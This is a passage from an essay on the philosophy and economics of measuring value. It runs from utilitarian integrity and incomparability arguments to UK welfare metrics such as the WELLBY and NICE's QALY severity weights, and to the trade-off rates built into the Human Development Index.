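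The philosopher Bernard Williams developed a version of this objection in 1973, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. Jim, a traveller, arrives in a town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, all twenty will die. Williams thinks Jim should probably accept, but he objects to how quickly utilitarians reach that answer. On their view, Jim is as responsible for what the captain will do if he refuses as for what he does himself, and his conviction that he must not kill is just one more item in the sum. Williams argues that it is absurd, and an attack on a man's integrity, to ask him to set aside the commitments his life is built around whenever the sum, which other people's projects have helped to determine, comes out against them.

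An obvious reply is that the captives have commitments too, and nineteen lives seem a lot to give up for Jim's integrity. In *Virtue Ethics* (1999), Nussbaum points out instead that Williams doesn't consider that Jim might have a utilitarian character, in which case his integrity would consist in doing what is best for everyone. She thinks the philosophers of the time encouraged this oversight by describing the utilitarian as a series of isolated choices.

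Edgeworth would reply that utilitarians need not think about utility all the time. A student with an hour to prove a theorem does better if he doesn't keep staring at the conclusion, and a good utilitarian doesn't have to consider the general good while kissing his wife. But Edgeworth also says that we can recognise a pure utilitarian by his willingness, in a cool moment, to sacrifice his own greatest happiness to that of others. Williams could object that a commitment one is always ready to give up may not be much of a commitment. The replies show that a utilitarian can have integrity if he is a rather unusual person. They don't help someone whose deepest commitments are to particular people or to his own work, unless he is willing to change.

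### Did they think wants were fixed?

Bentham says that his theory is nothing new, because people already reason as it describes whenever they see their own interest clearly. If he is right, measurement would make their reasoning more accurate without changing their aims. His claim is good evidence for the charge that he overlooked how measuring influences the people who measure.

Elsewhere Bentham was less naive. He included education and government among the circumstances that affect how people feel pleasure and pain, and, as *Bentham on Mensuration* points out, he understood that these feelings usually depend on beliefs and attitudes that people acquire from society. He noticed that in England, paying informers for helping to prosecute crimes could dishonour them, because the public assumed that they did it for the money, so he suggested paying only their expenses. In 1791 he promised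 that his panopticon, a prison where inmates can never tell whether an inspector is watching them, would reform their morals, so he can't have thought that character was fixed.

Mill thought that Bentham had still missed half of morality, which is self-education, the training of one's own feelings and will. Mill called this "a blank in Bentham's system". He argued that the other half, the regulation of outward actions, can't do without it, because we often don't know how an action will affect people until we know how it will affect their desires. He likewise complained that Bentham could show a society how to protect its material interests but had little to say about national character, on which Mill thought those interests depended.

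Bentham's remarks on lotteries illustrate the difference. He compared the long pleasure of hoping to win with the brief pain of drawing a blank, and could not believe that the pain would be greater, even for the most melancholy people. Mill would ask what years of hoping for luck do to someone's willingness to work. Bentham could count this effect under fecundity and purity, as long as it led to later pleasures or pains. But those later feelings depend on what the person has become. A lottery that left people idle and easily pleased might do well in Bentham's calculation, but Mill would think that something had gone wrong.

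Mill thought education and opportunity partly shape what people want. In *Utilitarianism*, he says many people turn to lower pleasures because they have lost the capacity for higher ones after having no time or chance to use it. To compare the two kinds of pleasure, he relies on judges who can still enjoy both, and these judges might also help assess a change in someone's values.

### From pleasure to preference

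Jevons, quoted in *Economic essays*, found a unit of pleasure "difficult even to conceive". But he thought amounts of feeling continually prompt us to buy and sell, work and rest, so an economist might study these effects without measuring the feelings directly. Later economists found they did not need to refer to feelings at all for many purposes.

In modern economics, a utility function is a rule that gives a higher number to whatever a person would choose over the alternatives. If a woman chooses a walk over a party, the function can give them 2 and 1, or 200 and 1. Both pairs of numbers record the same choice, and neither means that she will enjoy the walk twice or 200 times as much. Her choices have to be consistent enough for such a function to exist, but she doesn't have to be seeking pleasure.

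This drops much of what critics found naive. Economists no longer need to assume that all motives aim at pleasure, or that pleasures come in units. In this basic version, they also can't add one person's utility to another's, so they can't calculate Edgeworth's grand total. They still assume that each person has a single ranking of everything, from justice to dinner, and they often take that ranking as given. Nussbaum objects to versions of economics that treat preferences as originating outside the theory and closed to reasoning. She thinks people can deliberate about which ends to have, as well as how to achieve them.

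The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked the single ranking in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*. He begins with Edgeworth, who adopted self-interest as the first principle of economics although he didn't believe real people were so selfish. Sen argues that the modern theory makes everyone self-interested by definition. If whatever I choose counts as what I prefer, and whatever I prefer counts as serving my interests, I can't act against my interests.

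Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. You feel sympathy if hearing about torture makes you miserable, and you may then try to stop it partly for your own sake. Commitment is when it doesn't make you feel any worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it. A committed person may knowingly choose what is worse for herself. Sen calls someone with only one preference ranking for all purposes a "rational fool", because he can't distinguish what he wants from what would be good for him or what he thinks he ought to do. Sen suggests that people also rank their rankings, as when someone wishes she preferred vegetables to meat.

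An economist can reply that a utility function was never meant to explain why people choose as they do. It can record choices made from commitment just as well as selfish ones, and it may predict both. That seems a good defence of the function as a record of choices, but the economist who makes it must give up the claim that a higher number means a better life for the chooser. If a woman gives up her holiday to campaign against torture, her utility function ranks the campaign above the holiday, but we can't infer that the campaign was better for her.

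Taking wants as given can be harmless too. An economist studying how a rise in the price of bread affects this month's shopping may reasonably assume that people's liking for bread won't change during the month. The assumption becomes naive when the policy under study could change what people want. Suppose factory workers prefer evenings with their friends to overtime. Their employer starts publishing a weekly table of hours worked, and a year later they prefer the overtime. More overtime makes their lives worse by their old preferences and better by their new ones, and we can't use either set of preferences to decide which set should count.

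Nussbaum says that the great utilitarians did think about character, but that many lesser ones, especially in economics, neglected it. The charge of naivety about wants therefore applies more to some economists than to Bentham, and hardly at all to Mill. Mill would ask how the table had affected the workers, and whether people who knew both ways of life would choose the overtime. An economist who takes the workers' latest choices as given has no reason to ask either question.

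## Can one number represent goods that have no common unit?

The utility functions of modern economics need no common unit, because they only have to give the better option the higher number. If someone can rank every combination of friendship and knowledge, an economist may be able to number the combinations in that order without saying how much knowledge a friendship is worth. Whether this is possible depends on the ranking.

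### Rankings that numbers can match

Numbers can represent a ranking only if the ranking is complete and transitive, because the order of numbers by size is both. A ranking is complete if, of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means, for example, that if a life of friendship is at least as good as a life of study, and a life of study is at least as good as a life of games, then a life of friendship is at least as good as a life of games.

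If there are only finitely many options, any complete and transitive ranking can be represented by numbers. We can start with the worst option and count upwards, giving equally good options the same number. But when goods vary continuously, there are infinitely many combinations, and numbers may not be able to represent the ranking. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that suitable numbers exist if the ranking is also continuous. Hedden and Nebel (2024) explain in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* that this means a better option stays better than a worse one after small enough changes to either or both.

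Debreu also gave an example of a ranking that no assignment of numbers can represent. Suppose friendship and knowledge can each take any value from 0 to 1. The life with more friendship is always better, and knowledge matters only when friendship is equal. Mill's judges, who would not give up poetry for any amount of push-pin, rank those two pleasures this way. The ranking is complete and transitive, but it isn't continuous. A life with friendship 0.5 and full knowledge is better than one with friendship 0.5 and no knowledge, but it becomes the worse one if it loses any friendship at all.

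Suppose someone claims to have found a number u(f, k) for every life with friendship f and knowledge k. Whenever g is a higher level of friendship than f, the numbers must satisfy

u(f, 0) < u(f, 1) < u(g, 0).

So each level of friendship has its own interval, running from the number for no knowledge to the number for full knowledge, and the intervals never overlap. There is a fraction between any two different numbers, so we could give each level of friendship a different fraction from its own interval. But there aren't enough fractions to do this. Mathematicians can arrange all the fractions in one endless list, and no such list can include every number between 0 and 1.

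Despite this result, a single number can represent some rankings that put friendship before knowledge. Suppose friendship (f) comes only in whole steps, while knowledge (k) can grow without limit. Then the formula f + k/(1 + k) ranks lives correctly, because k/(1 + k) never reaches 1. A life with friendship 3 and knowledge 9 gets 3.9, and a life with friendship 4 and no knowledge gets 4. Anyone who knows the formula can also recover both scores from 3.9, which nobody could do with the town's total of 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that enough of one good may outrank any amount of another even though both have precise values on one scale. But these numbers show only the order of the lives, so the gap between 3.9 and 4 doesn't measure how much better the second life is.

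### A small improvement

All this assumes that the ranking is complete. The best-known argument against completeness starts from choices like Raz's between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equal, even a slight improvement to one would make it better than the other. Chang, in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 1997 collection, raises the clarinettist's salary by ten dollars. It seems reasonable to deny that the raise makes music the better career. If it doesn't, the two careers weren't equal to begin with. The argument is older than Raz's example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

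Suppose a woman is choosing between teaching, which scores 8 for meaning and 3 for money, and banking, which scores 3 for meaning and 8 for money. She thinks meaning should have a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest going to money, but nothing she cares about favors one weight in that range over another. Then the school offers slightly higher pay, which raises teaching's money score to 3.5.

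| Weight on meaning | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching (8, 3) | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Banking (3, 8) | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Better-paid teaching (8, 3.5) | 5.3 | 5.75 | 6.2 |

Teaching wins at some weights and banking at others. The raise improves teaching at every weight, but banking still beats better-paid teaching whenever the weight on meaning is below about 0.47. An adviser who fixes the weight at 0.5 will find that teaching and banking tie at 5.5, so better-paid teaching wins. That result comes from the adviser's choice of weight, because banking would have won at 0.45 and nothing in the woman's values favours 0.5 over 0.45.

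A raise that lifted teaching's score for money above about 4.67 would make it better than banking at every weight in her range. If the score fell below 0.5, banking would be better at every weight. Her values therefore give useful guidance, but they leave a wide zone between those scores where neither career is better at all the weights she accepts.

### Incomparable, on a par or vague?

The range of weights describes this pattern but doesn't explain it. The philosopher Donald Regan thinks that one career must be better or the two must be exactly equal, and that we can't tell which. He thinks such cases are too hard for anyone to be justified in saying that neither career is better. Chang replies with the example of a hiring committee comparing the philosophical talent of a metaphysician and a moral philosopher. The members read all the candidates' work, consult experts, deliberate at length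 and conclude that neither is more talented, and they don't see this as admitting ignorance. Regan can say they are mistaken, but he has to explain why careful people make this mistake so often.

Raz, who also holds that refusing some comparisons is part of friendship, thinks that options like the two careers are incomparable. Neither is better, they are not equal, and there is nothing more to know about how they compare. Chang objects that the same pattern appears where incomparability is hard to believe. Two philosophers might be almost equally talented, one with slightly better technique and the other with slightly clearer writing. A tiny improvement in one needn't make her better than the other, but two people so close in talent can surely be compared.

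Chang's explanation is that options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She asks whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. But Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter. A series of imaginary painters, each slightly more creative than the one before, could lead from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. Chang thinks a small difference in creativity can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every painter in the series, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". People once argued in the same way that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains we remove, since one grain can never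 make the difference. If Elson is right, options could still be on a par, but we would have less reason to believe that they are.

The philosopher John Broome attributes the problem entirely to vagueness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he holds one career fixed as a standard and orders versions of the other from worse to better. In the example, banking is the standard and the versions of teaching differ in pay, so the disputed zone runs from a money score of 0.5 to about 4.67. Raz holds that throughout this zone it is false that either career is better, while Broome thinks it is neither true nor false, just as it can be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

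His argument relies on what he calls the collapsing principle, which here implies that if it is false that banking is better, and not false that teaching is better, then teaching is better. Suppose there were a zone in which both claims are false. Its upper edge would surely be blurred, so at some level of pay it would be neither true nor false that teaching is better. It would still be false that banking is better, because teaching pays more there than it does inside the zone. By the collapsing principle, it would then be true that teaching is better, which contradicts the assumption of a blurred edge. Broome concludes that there is no such zone.

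Several philosophers have offered counterexamples to the collapsing principle, and *Incommensurability and Vagueness* gives a formal model of value that allows both vagueness and options that are neither better, worse nor equal. Broome's proof is therefore doubtful, although his explanation has the advantage of relying only on vagueness, which we already accept in plenty of ordinary words. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes the more modest claim that the argument in its title can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness. That seems right, because the woman would be equally reluctant to say that the raise settles the matter in either case.

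How to interpret the adviser's weight of 0.5 depends on which explanation is correct. If Regan is right, 0.5 is a guess at the true weight, and better evidence might improve it. If Broome is right, it is a reasonable convention that draws a sharp line where there was none, like a law that sets the age of adulthood at eighteen. If Raz or Chang is right, the tie it produces is false. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, conclude more generally that if some options are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to others, real numbers can't represent their values accurately.

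### Leaving the gap open

The adviser could instead keep the whole range of weights and call one career better only if it scores higher at every weight. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of value, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers a natural way to interpret this rule. On his account, one option is better than another when any rational person must prefer it, and two options are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either. Each weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would then represent a preference the woman may reasonably have.

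The result is a partial ordering, a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked. A still more cautious method uses no weights and ranks one option above another only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. To see which pairs each method can rank, suppose the woman could also take an office job that scores 4 for meaning and 4 for money.

| Options | No weights | Weights from 0.4 to 0.6 | Weight of 0.5 |
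|---|---|---|---|
| Better-paid teaching or teaching | Better-paid teaching | Better-paid teaching | Better-paid teaching |
| Teaching or the office job | No verdict | Teaching | Teaching |
| Teaching or banking | No verdict | No verdict | Tie |
| Better-paid teaching or banking | No verdict | No verdict | Better-paid teaching |

The office job scores 4 at every weight, while teaching and banking never score below 5. The range of weights is therefore enough to rule out the office job, although it pays slightly better than either teaching post, and also teaching without the raise. This leaves the woman with a shortlist of two, which is often as much as people expect from advice.

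One number can't represent this partial ordering, but two can. Since the scores change steadily with the weight, an option that scores higher at both 0.4 and 0.6 also scores higher at every weight in between. The adviser can give teaching the pair (5.0, 6.0), banking (6.0, 5.0) and better-paid teaching (5.3, 6.2), and call one option better when both of its numbers are higher. The raise makes teaching better at every weight even though the ranges for teaching and better-paid teaching overlap, so the pairs shouldn't be read as margins of error.

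Amartya Sen's intersection method is more general because its rankings don't have to come from weights. It starts with several complete rankings that all seem reasonable and keeps only the comparisons on which they agree. Suppose we add a ranking that judges each career by its lower score, on the ground that a good life shouldn't go badly wrong in any respect. This ranking puts the office job above teaching, by 4 to 3, so the rankings no longer agree on which of the two is better. They all still agree that better-paid teaching is better than teaching. The method also can't produce a circular ranking, because if every ranking puts X above Y and Y above Z, every ranking also puts X above Z.

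Ranking lives by which one scores higher on most of the goods could avoid gaps, but the ranking can go in a circle. Suppose that, on friendship, knowledge and pleasure, Ann's life scores 3, 2 and 1, Ben's scores 2, 1 and 3, and Cara's scores 1, 3 and 2. Ann's life beats Ben's on two of the three goods, Ben's beats Cara's on two, and Cara's beats Ann's on two, so giving each life a single number could not reproduce that ranking.

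Someone has to set the limits of the range, so a defender of single numbers may object that it only moves the arbitrary choice from 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.6. The objection has some force, since it would be odd if a money score of 4.66 left the matter open while 4.68 settled it. But an error in the limits does less harm than an error in a single weight. If the right range is 0.38 to 0.62, an adviser using 0.4 to 0.6 may give a verdict in a few cases where there should be none, while an adviser using a single weight gives a verdict in every case.

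### Scales of different kinds

In the careers example, both goods had scores that we could multiply and add. Some goods may not allow this. Hedden and Nebel imagine a view of welfare on which pleasure has a ratio scale, preference satisfaction has an interval scale, and contemplating beauty has only an ordinal scale. Suppose one life scores 4 for satisfaction and 1 for beauty, and another scores 2 for each. The totals are 5 and 4. But if the beauty scores are only ranks, we could just as well replace 1 and 2 with 1 and 10. The totals are then 5 and 12, so the second life comes out better, though neither life has changed.

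Anna Khmelnitskaya, a social choice theorist, proved that the problem extends beyond addition. Hedden and Nebel present a version of her theorem about rules that turn scores on several goods into one overall ranking. The rule must give a complete and transitive ranking for any set of scores, and how it ranks two options may depend only on those options' scores. An option that is better in every respect must be better overall, and the ranking must be continuous. Relabeling the scales in ways that their types allow must not change the ranking. If the goods fall into two or more groups whose scales can't be compared, the ranking given by any rule that meets these conditions depends on only one group.

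The case of just two goods, satisfaction and beauty, shows why. Suppose one life has more satisfaction and the other has more beauty. Relabelling the two scales can turn the scores in this conflict into those in any other such conflict. The rule must rank the lives the same way before and after, so the same good must decide every conflict. (The conflicts can't all be ties, because then two lives could tie with the same third life even though one was better than the other in both respects.) Suppose that good is satisfaction. Beauty could still decide between lives with equal satisfaction, but that would be a strict priority like the one in Debreu's example, which continuity rules out, so beauty never counts.

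We could avoid the problem by accepting a partial ordering. Hedden and Nebel are reluctant to do this because they lean towards the view that every comparative, such as "taller" or "better", gives a complete ranking. We could also give up continuity, but they think the resulting priorities are too extreme for most concepts. Or we could compare the scales directly, but they doubt that it makes sense to ask whether a person has more knowledge than pleasure.

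Hedden and Nebel's own solution is to reject the condition about relabelling. Suppose two people measure the same boxes, and one writes down numbers twice as large as the other's. That person may have used half-inches instead of inches, or the two may disagree about how big the boxes are. We can't tell which from the numbers alone. A change of unit shouldn't affect an overall ranking, but a real difference in size might. Khmelnitskaya's conditions treat the two alike, which is how the argument about satisfaction and beauty could extend from one conflict to every other, even though the other conflicts involve lives that really are different. Hedden and Nebel therefore replace the numbers with the amounts they stand for, such as 5 kilograms instead of 5. A rule can then count an hour of some pleasure as making up for a certain loss of beauty, and it will give the same answer if we write the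 hour as 60 minutes.

This is a good answer to the theorem, since the only obvious reason to ignore relabelling is that it changes nothing real. But it only shows that acceptable rules may exist. Hedden and Nebel don't recommend a rule for welfare or any other concept, and they describe the one they construct as a toy example. They build it by choosing a reference amount for each good, and this choice sets the trade-off rates, which pluralists complain the goods themselves don't supply. They also allow that it may be indeterminate which rule is right for a given concept, in which case we would again have a range of rules and no single number.

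### Are human attributes quantities?

Some critics think attributes such as happiness aren't quantities at all. Larroulet Philippi traces this "quantity objection" to critics of Gustav Fechner, who tried to measure the intensity of sensations in the nineteenth century. The mathematician Jules Tannery argued that adding to a length gives more length, but adding to a sensation may produce a different kind of sensation. If you hold an object while it heats up, for example, you feel warmth and eventually pain. Johannes von Kries thought it made no sense to call one pain exactly ten times as strong as another, and compared the attempt to asking what length is equal to a second.

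If happiness itself has only an order and is not a quantity, no future instrument will measure it in units. Larroulet Philippi separates this objection from two others. The first is that survey scores may not rise in step with happiness. Methodologists often give this warning, and some suggest that the relation is logarithmic. This is a complaint about surveys, and it assumes that happiness is a quantity, since only a quantity could have a logarithmic relation to a score. The second is that we can't measure sensations because we can't lay them end to end like rods. But we can't do that with temperatures or the masses of planets either, and we measure both.

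Optimists reply that temperature once seemed to be merely a matter of degree too. Scientists showed that it was a quantity over a long period, rather than by a single test, by proposing relations between temperature and other quantities, protecting their instruments from disturbances such as changes in air pressure, and checking their predictions. The psychologist Joel Michell answers that this success doesn't show that everything that comes in degrees is a quantity. Larroulet Philippi concludes that no version of the objection gives optimists a good reason to give up, partly because Michell describes the attributes in a way that optimists don't have to accept. But he thinks they now have a lot of work to do. Researchers routinely average happiness and depression scores to judge policies and drugs, which assumes that the optimists are at least roughly right.

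Even measuring happiness and knowledge perfectly would not give them a common unit. Von Kries's comparison of length and time supports this point better than the one he meant it to support. Length and time are both measurable, but no number of centimetres equals a second. Happiness and knowledge could likewise each be as measurable as length and still have no trade-off rate between them.

### Does every choice reveal a trade-off rate?

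Someone may reply that people trade goods against one another all the time, so each choice must reveal their rate of exchange. On this view, anyone who takes the job at the bank has set a rate between meaning and money, whether or not she admits it.

If the woman has a fixed weight and chooses banking over teaching, that one choice shows only that her weight on meaning is no more than 0.5. To find the weight, we would need many choices that all fit a single weight, and hers may not. Suppose she chooses teaching over banking on Monday, then chooses banking on Tuesday even though the school has offered the raise. Monday's choice requires a weight of at least 0.5 and Tuesday's requires one below about 0.47, so no weight fits both. Yet on both days, the career she chose was at least as good as the other at some weight she accepts.

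An economist may answer that she has changed her mind or is being irrational. In Chang's example of the danger, you exchange a cup of hot tea for coffee, which is neither better nor worse. Then you exchange the coffee for lukewarm tea, which is neither better nor worse than the coffee. Each exchange seems permissible, but you end up with worse tea than you started with. Chang challenges anyone who thinks we can justifiably choose between incomparable options to find a principled way of preventing this.

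You could refuse to accept anything worse than a drink you have already given up. You can then take the coffee, but not the lukewarm tea afterwards. This rule prevents the loss, though Chang could ask why tea you no longer have should still matter. The rule also makes your choices depend on earlier ones, so an observer would still find no fixed rate.

People may also change the criterion they use to choose. Chang imagines a judge at a piano competition who can't rank two finalists by musical talent but has to award the prize. The judge might pick the one with more delightful phrasing, or the one whose uncle is paying for the event. An observer who took the decision as a measurement of talent would be wrong. Chang points out that even a justified decision doesn't show that the finalists were comparable in talent.

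Working out the rates that choices imply can still be useful. Suppose a council spends £2 million on a road crossing that will save one life, after refusing to spend £1 million on fire alarms that would also have saved one. An analyst who calculates the price of a life in each decision will see that the council could have saved as many lives for half the money. But we can see this mistake by comparing lives with lives and pounds with pounds, without converting one into the other.

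## What do present measures of welfare keep, and what do they lose?

The council could compare a road crossing with fire alarms because both saved lives. A befriending service for lonely people and a training scheme for unemployed people have no such shared outcome. Officials can compare the two with a method from HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry. They estimate how each scheme would change people's answers to a survey question, then convert that change into pounds.

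### The WELLBY

The question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", answered on a scale from 0 to 10. One WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is a rise of one point for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the government's manual for assessing spending proposals, still refers officials to this guidance for the latest value. According to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), an MP asked the Chancellor in June whether she planned to update the guidance, and she announced no update.

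The £13,000 is the midpoint of two estimates. The lower one starts from the official value of a year in full health, £70,158. People with no health problems rate their lives at about 8 out of 10, so the Treasury's analysts needed to know which score is as bad as being dead. A small study put it at about 2. But far more people report a score of 2 or less than take their own lives, so the analysts assumed 1. A healthy year is then worth 7 points, and each point is worth £70,158 ÷ 7 = £10,023. If they had used 2, a point would have been worth £11,693.

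The higher estimate comes from the link between income and satisfaction. In the study the Treasury relies on, satisfaction rises by 1.96 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of income. At average earnings of £30,673, small gains in satisfaction therefore cost £15,649 per point (£30,673 ÷ 1.96). The two methods measure different things, and there is no reason to think the midpoint is more accurate than either end. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* recommends a range rather than a single figure, and lists ease of use among its criteria.

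The guidance also gives illustrative values. Going from moderate to mild loneliness adds 0.7 points, or £9,100 a year. Unemployment takes away 0.46 points, or £5,980 a year, on top of the lost wages. An analyst who used these figures would value easing two people's loneliness (£18,200) slightly more than sparing three people the non-financial harm of unemployment (£17,940). The Treasury warns that it isn't clear how much of the difference loneliness itself causes. Better evidence would change the figures, but analysts would still weigh loneliness against unemployment at a fixed rate.

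Suppose an unemployed man takes a job far from home. He gains 0.46 points from working and loses 0.3 because he rarely sees his friends. The total shows a gain of 0.16 and hides the loss of friendship, as the town's total did when it added friendship to knowledge.

The total leaves out some goods. The Office for National Statistics also asks people how worthwhile their activities are, how happy they felt yesterday and how anxious they felt. The Treasury has no standard method for pricing changes in those answers. A woman who gives up an easy life to care for her father might report that her life is less satisfying but more worthwhile, and only the fall in satisfaction would have a price. The Treasury also has little confidence in estimates of small changes, such as a few more trips to the cinema. It assumes that a step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as one from 7 to 8, and that a point means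 the same for everybody. Critics of happiness scales dispute both assumptions.

The best argument for the WELLBY is that officials who leave loneliness out of their calculations may end up treating it as worth nothing. HM Treasury makes a similar argument about deaths, saying that analysts who put no value on small changes in the risk of dying effectively treat human safety as worth nothing.

### The QALY and the return of severity

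The healthy year in the Treasury's calculation is a quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses QALYs to judge which medicines the health service in England should pay for. A year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0, so four years at a quality of 0.5 make 2 QALYs.

ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) explains how a patient's condition becomes a single score. A questionnaire covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems, which gives 3,125 combinations. A table called a value set lists how much to subtract from the score for each problem, based on its severity.

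Members of the public supply the trade-off rates. For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, researchers interviewed 1,200 adults in 2023 using time trade-off. Someone who considers ten years in a condition as good as seven years in full health gives that condition a value of 0.7. The worst condition scored −0.567, so people on average thought it worse than being dead. Anxiety and depression lowered the scores more than they had in a similar study in the 1990s. NICE said on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new values, according to ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*. A drug for depression may therefore be credited with more QALYs than before, even if it gives patients the same relief.

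An average value set may not match anyone's own priorities. A pianist, for example, might dread stiff hands more than anxiety, but NICE would apply the national value set to her. *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK* (Schneider, 2024) used an online survey to build a separate value set for each of 874 people, so that their values could be compared with those of groups and of the whole sample.

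The Treasury and NICE use different prices for a QALY. The Treasury's figure of £70,158 is based on what people say they would pay to reduce risks to life. NICE's standard limit on what the health service pays per QALY has been £25,000 to £35,000 since NICE raised it in April 2026. Its chief executive at the time said that the government should decide how much the country spends on health, and that the new limit was also meant to support the life sciences industry. The limit therefore partly reflects industrial policy.

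A QALY normally counts the same whoever receives it. Ten people with a mild illness who each gain a tenth of a QALY count as much as one dying patient who gains a whole one. Many people think the dying patient has a stronger claim. In 2022 NICE began to give extra weight to health gains for people with severe conditions. *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024, updated September 2026) gives the rules. NICE estimates how many QALYs patients can expect under current care and compares this with how many other people of their age and sex can expect.

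| Weight on each QALY gained | Share of future QALYs lost | Number of future QALYs lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 85% | Less than 12 |
| 1.2 | 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | At least 95% | At least 18 |

NICE uses whichever column gives the higher weight. Wailoo imagines 20-year-olds who would normally live to 80 in full health, but whose illness halves their quality of life and kills them at 70. They can expect 25 QALYs instead of 60, so they lose 35, or 58%. NICE discounts future QALYs by 3.5% a year, which reduces the 60 to about 25 and the 25 to about 12. The loss is then about 13, which earns a weight of 1.2. Without discounting, the loss of 35 would earn the top weight of 1.7. Old people have fewer QALYs left to lose, so they usually have to qualify by percentage. A patient who would otherwise expect 8 discounted QALYs and loses 7.7, or 96%, gets the 1.7 weight.

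OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* explains that the severity weight lowers the effective cost of each QALY. A weight of 1.7 lowers a treatment's cost from £50,000 per QALY to about £29,400, which is within NICE's limit, but a weight of 1.2 lowers it only to about £41,700, which is above the limit. Patients who lose 94.9% of their future health could therefore miss a drug that patients who lose 95% would get.

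The weights bring severity back into the decision, but as another quantity to multiply. They also don't come purely from a judgment about how much severity matters, because they replaced an earlier rule for patients near the end of life and NICE intended the change to be cost-neutral. Wailoo, Gorrod and Dunning (2026), in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, examined 555 decisions to see whether it was. A NICE *Board meeting* paper reports that the average weight has stayed close to its old level, and promises an investigation if it falls below 1.10 for two consecutive quarters. Under this arrangement, NICE would have no reason to change the weights if the public came to care twice as much about severity.

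The formula leaves out other claims. Wailoo notes that it ignores past health, so having been ill since childhood adds no weight to a patient's claim. Committees may consider other factors, but only severity has a fixed definition and weight.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme has published the Human Development Index (HDI) since 1990. It combines life expectancy, education and income for each country. Amartya Sen, who helped design it, has recalled that he was reluctant to reduce so much to one number. The economist Mahbub ul Haq, who founded the index, persuaded him that only an equally crude measure could compete with national income for attention.

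Let L be life expectancy in years and Y be national income per person, in dollars adjusted for differences in prices. The index uses three scores:

- Health: H = (L − 20) ÷ 65
- Education: E = the average of expected years of schooling ÷ 18 and adults' actual years of schooling ÷ 15
- Income: I = ln(Y ÷ 100) ÷ ln(750)

The Human Development Index (HDI) is the cube root of H × E × I, the product of a country's health, education and income scores. The income score uses the logarithm of income per person, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 raises it as much as going from $10,000 to $20,000. Multiplying the scores gives a lower HDI when they are uneven. Three scores of 0.7 give an HDI of 0.70, while scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have the same average but give 0.62. A reader who sees only the HDI can't tell whether a country is healthy and badly educated or the reverse.

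The formula fixes a trade-off rate between life and money, although the index doesn't report it. One more year of life expectancy raises the health score by a fraction 1 ÷ (L − 20) of itself. One more dollar raises the income score by a fraction 1 ÷ (Y × ln(Y/100)) of itself. Equal proportional rises in any score have the same effect on the HDI, so an extra year counts as much as extra income of about

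Y × ln(Y/100) ÷ (L − 20).

In the Human Development Index, an extra year of life expectancy counts as about $58 of income per person in a country with an income of $1,000 per person and a life expectancy of 60. In a country with an income of $50,000 and a life expectancy of 80, it counts as about $5,180. If the poorer country's education score is 0.4, an extra year of schooling for the average adult there counts as about $192, or more than three years of life expectancy.

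The economist Martin Ravallion criticised these rates in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012). Until 2010 the HDI was a simple average of the three scores, and an extra year of life in the poorer country would have counted as about $100. The new formula was meant to stop a high score from fully making up for a low one, but it also reduced the weight on long life in poor countries. Ravallion calculated that an extra year of life in Zimbabwe counted as only about 50 cents, because income there was barely above the minimum the index then used. He thought the value given to schooling was far too high, and that a different formula could have limited substitution without these results.

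Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who had worked on the new index, replied in 2011 to an earlier version of his criticism. They argued that the HDI measures people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, so its trade-off rates don't put a price on life. Their argument has some merit, because an extra year of life raises the health score by 2.5% in the poorer country and 1.7% in the richer one, so the formula doesn't treat a poor person's year as a smaller achievement. The dollar figure is low because an extra dollar raises a very poor country's income score so much.

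However, the reply doesn't help a government that wants to use the index to choose a policy. Suppose a health programme would add a year to life expectancy in the poorer country but reduce income by $60 a person. The programme would lower the country's HDI, but I doubt many people there would think this a good reason to reject it. Ravallion also makes a more modest request that seems hard to refuse, which is that the publishers state the rates openly.

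Chamberlain (2021), in *The Capabilities Approach to Well-being*, argues that a measure conflicts with Sen's view of capabilities if it always produces a complete ranking by trading them against each other. Sen accepts that we can often compare different capabilities, but he does not accept that a gain in one can generally make up for a loss in another. Chamberlain still thinks such measures can be useful as rough guides, for example to keep an international discussion going. Haq wanted the index for a similar reason.

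### Dashboards

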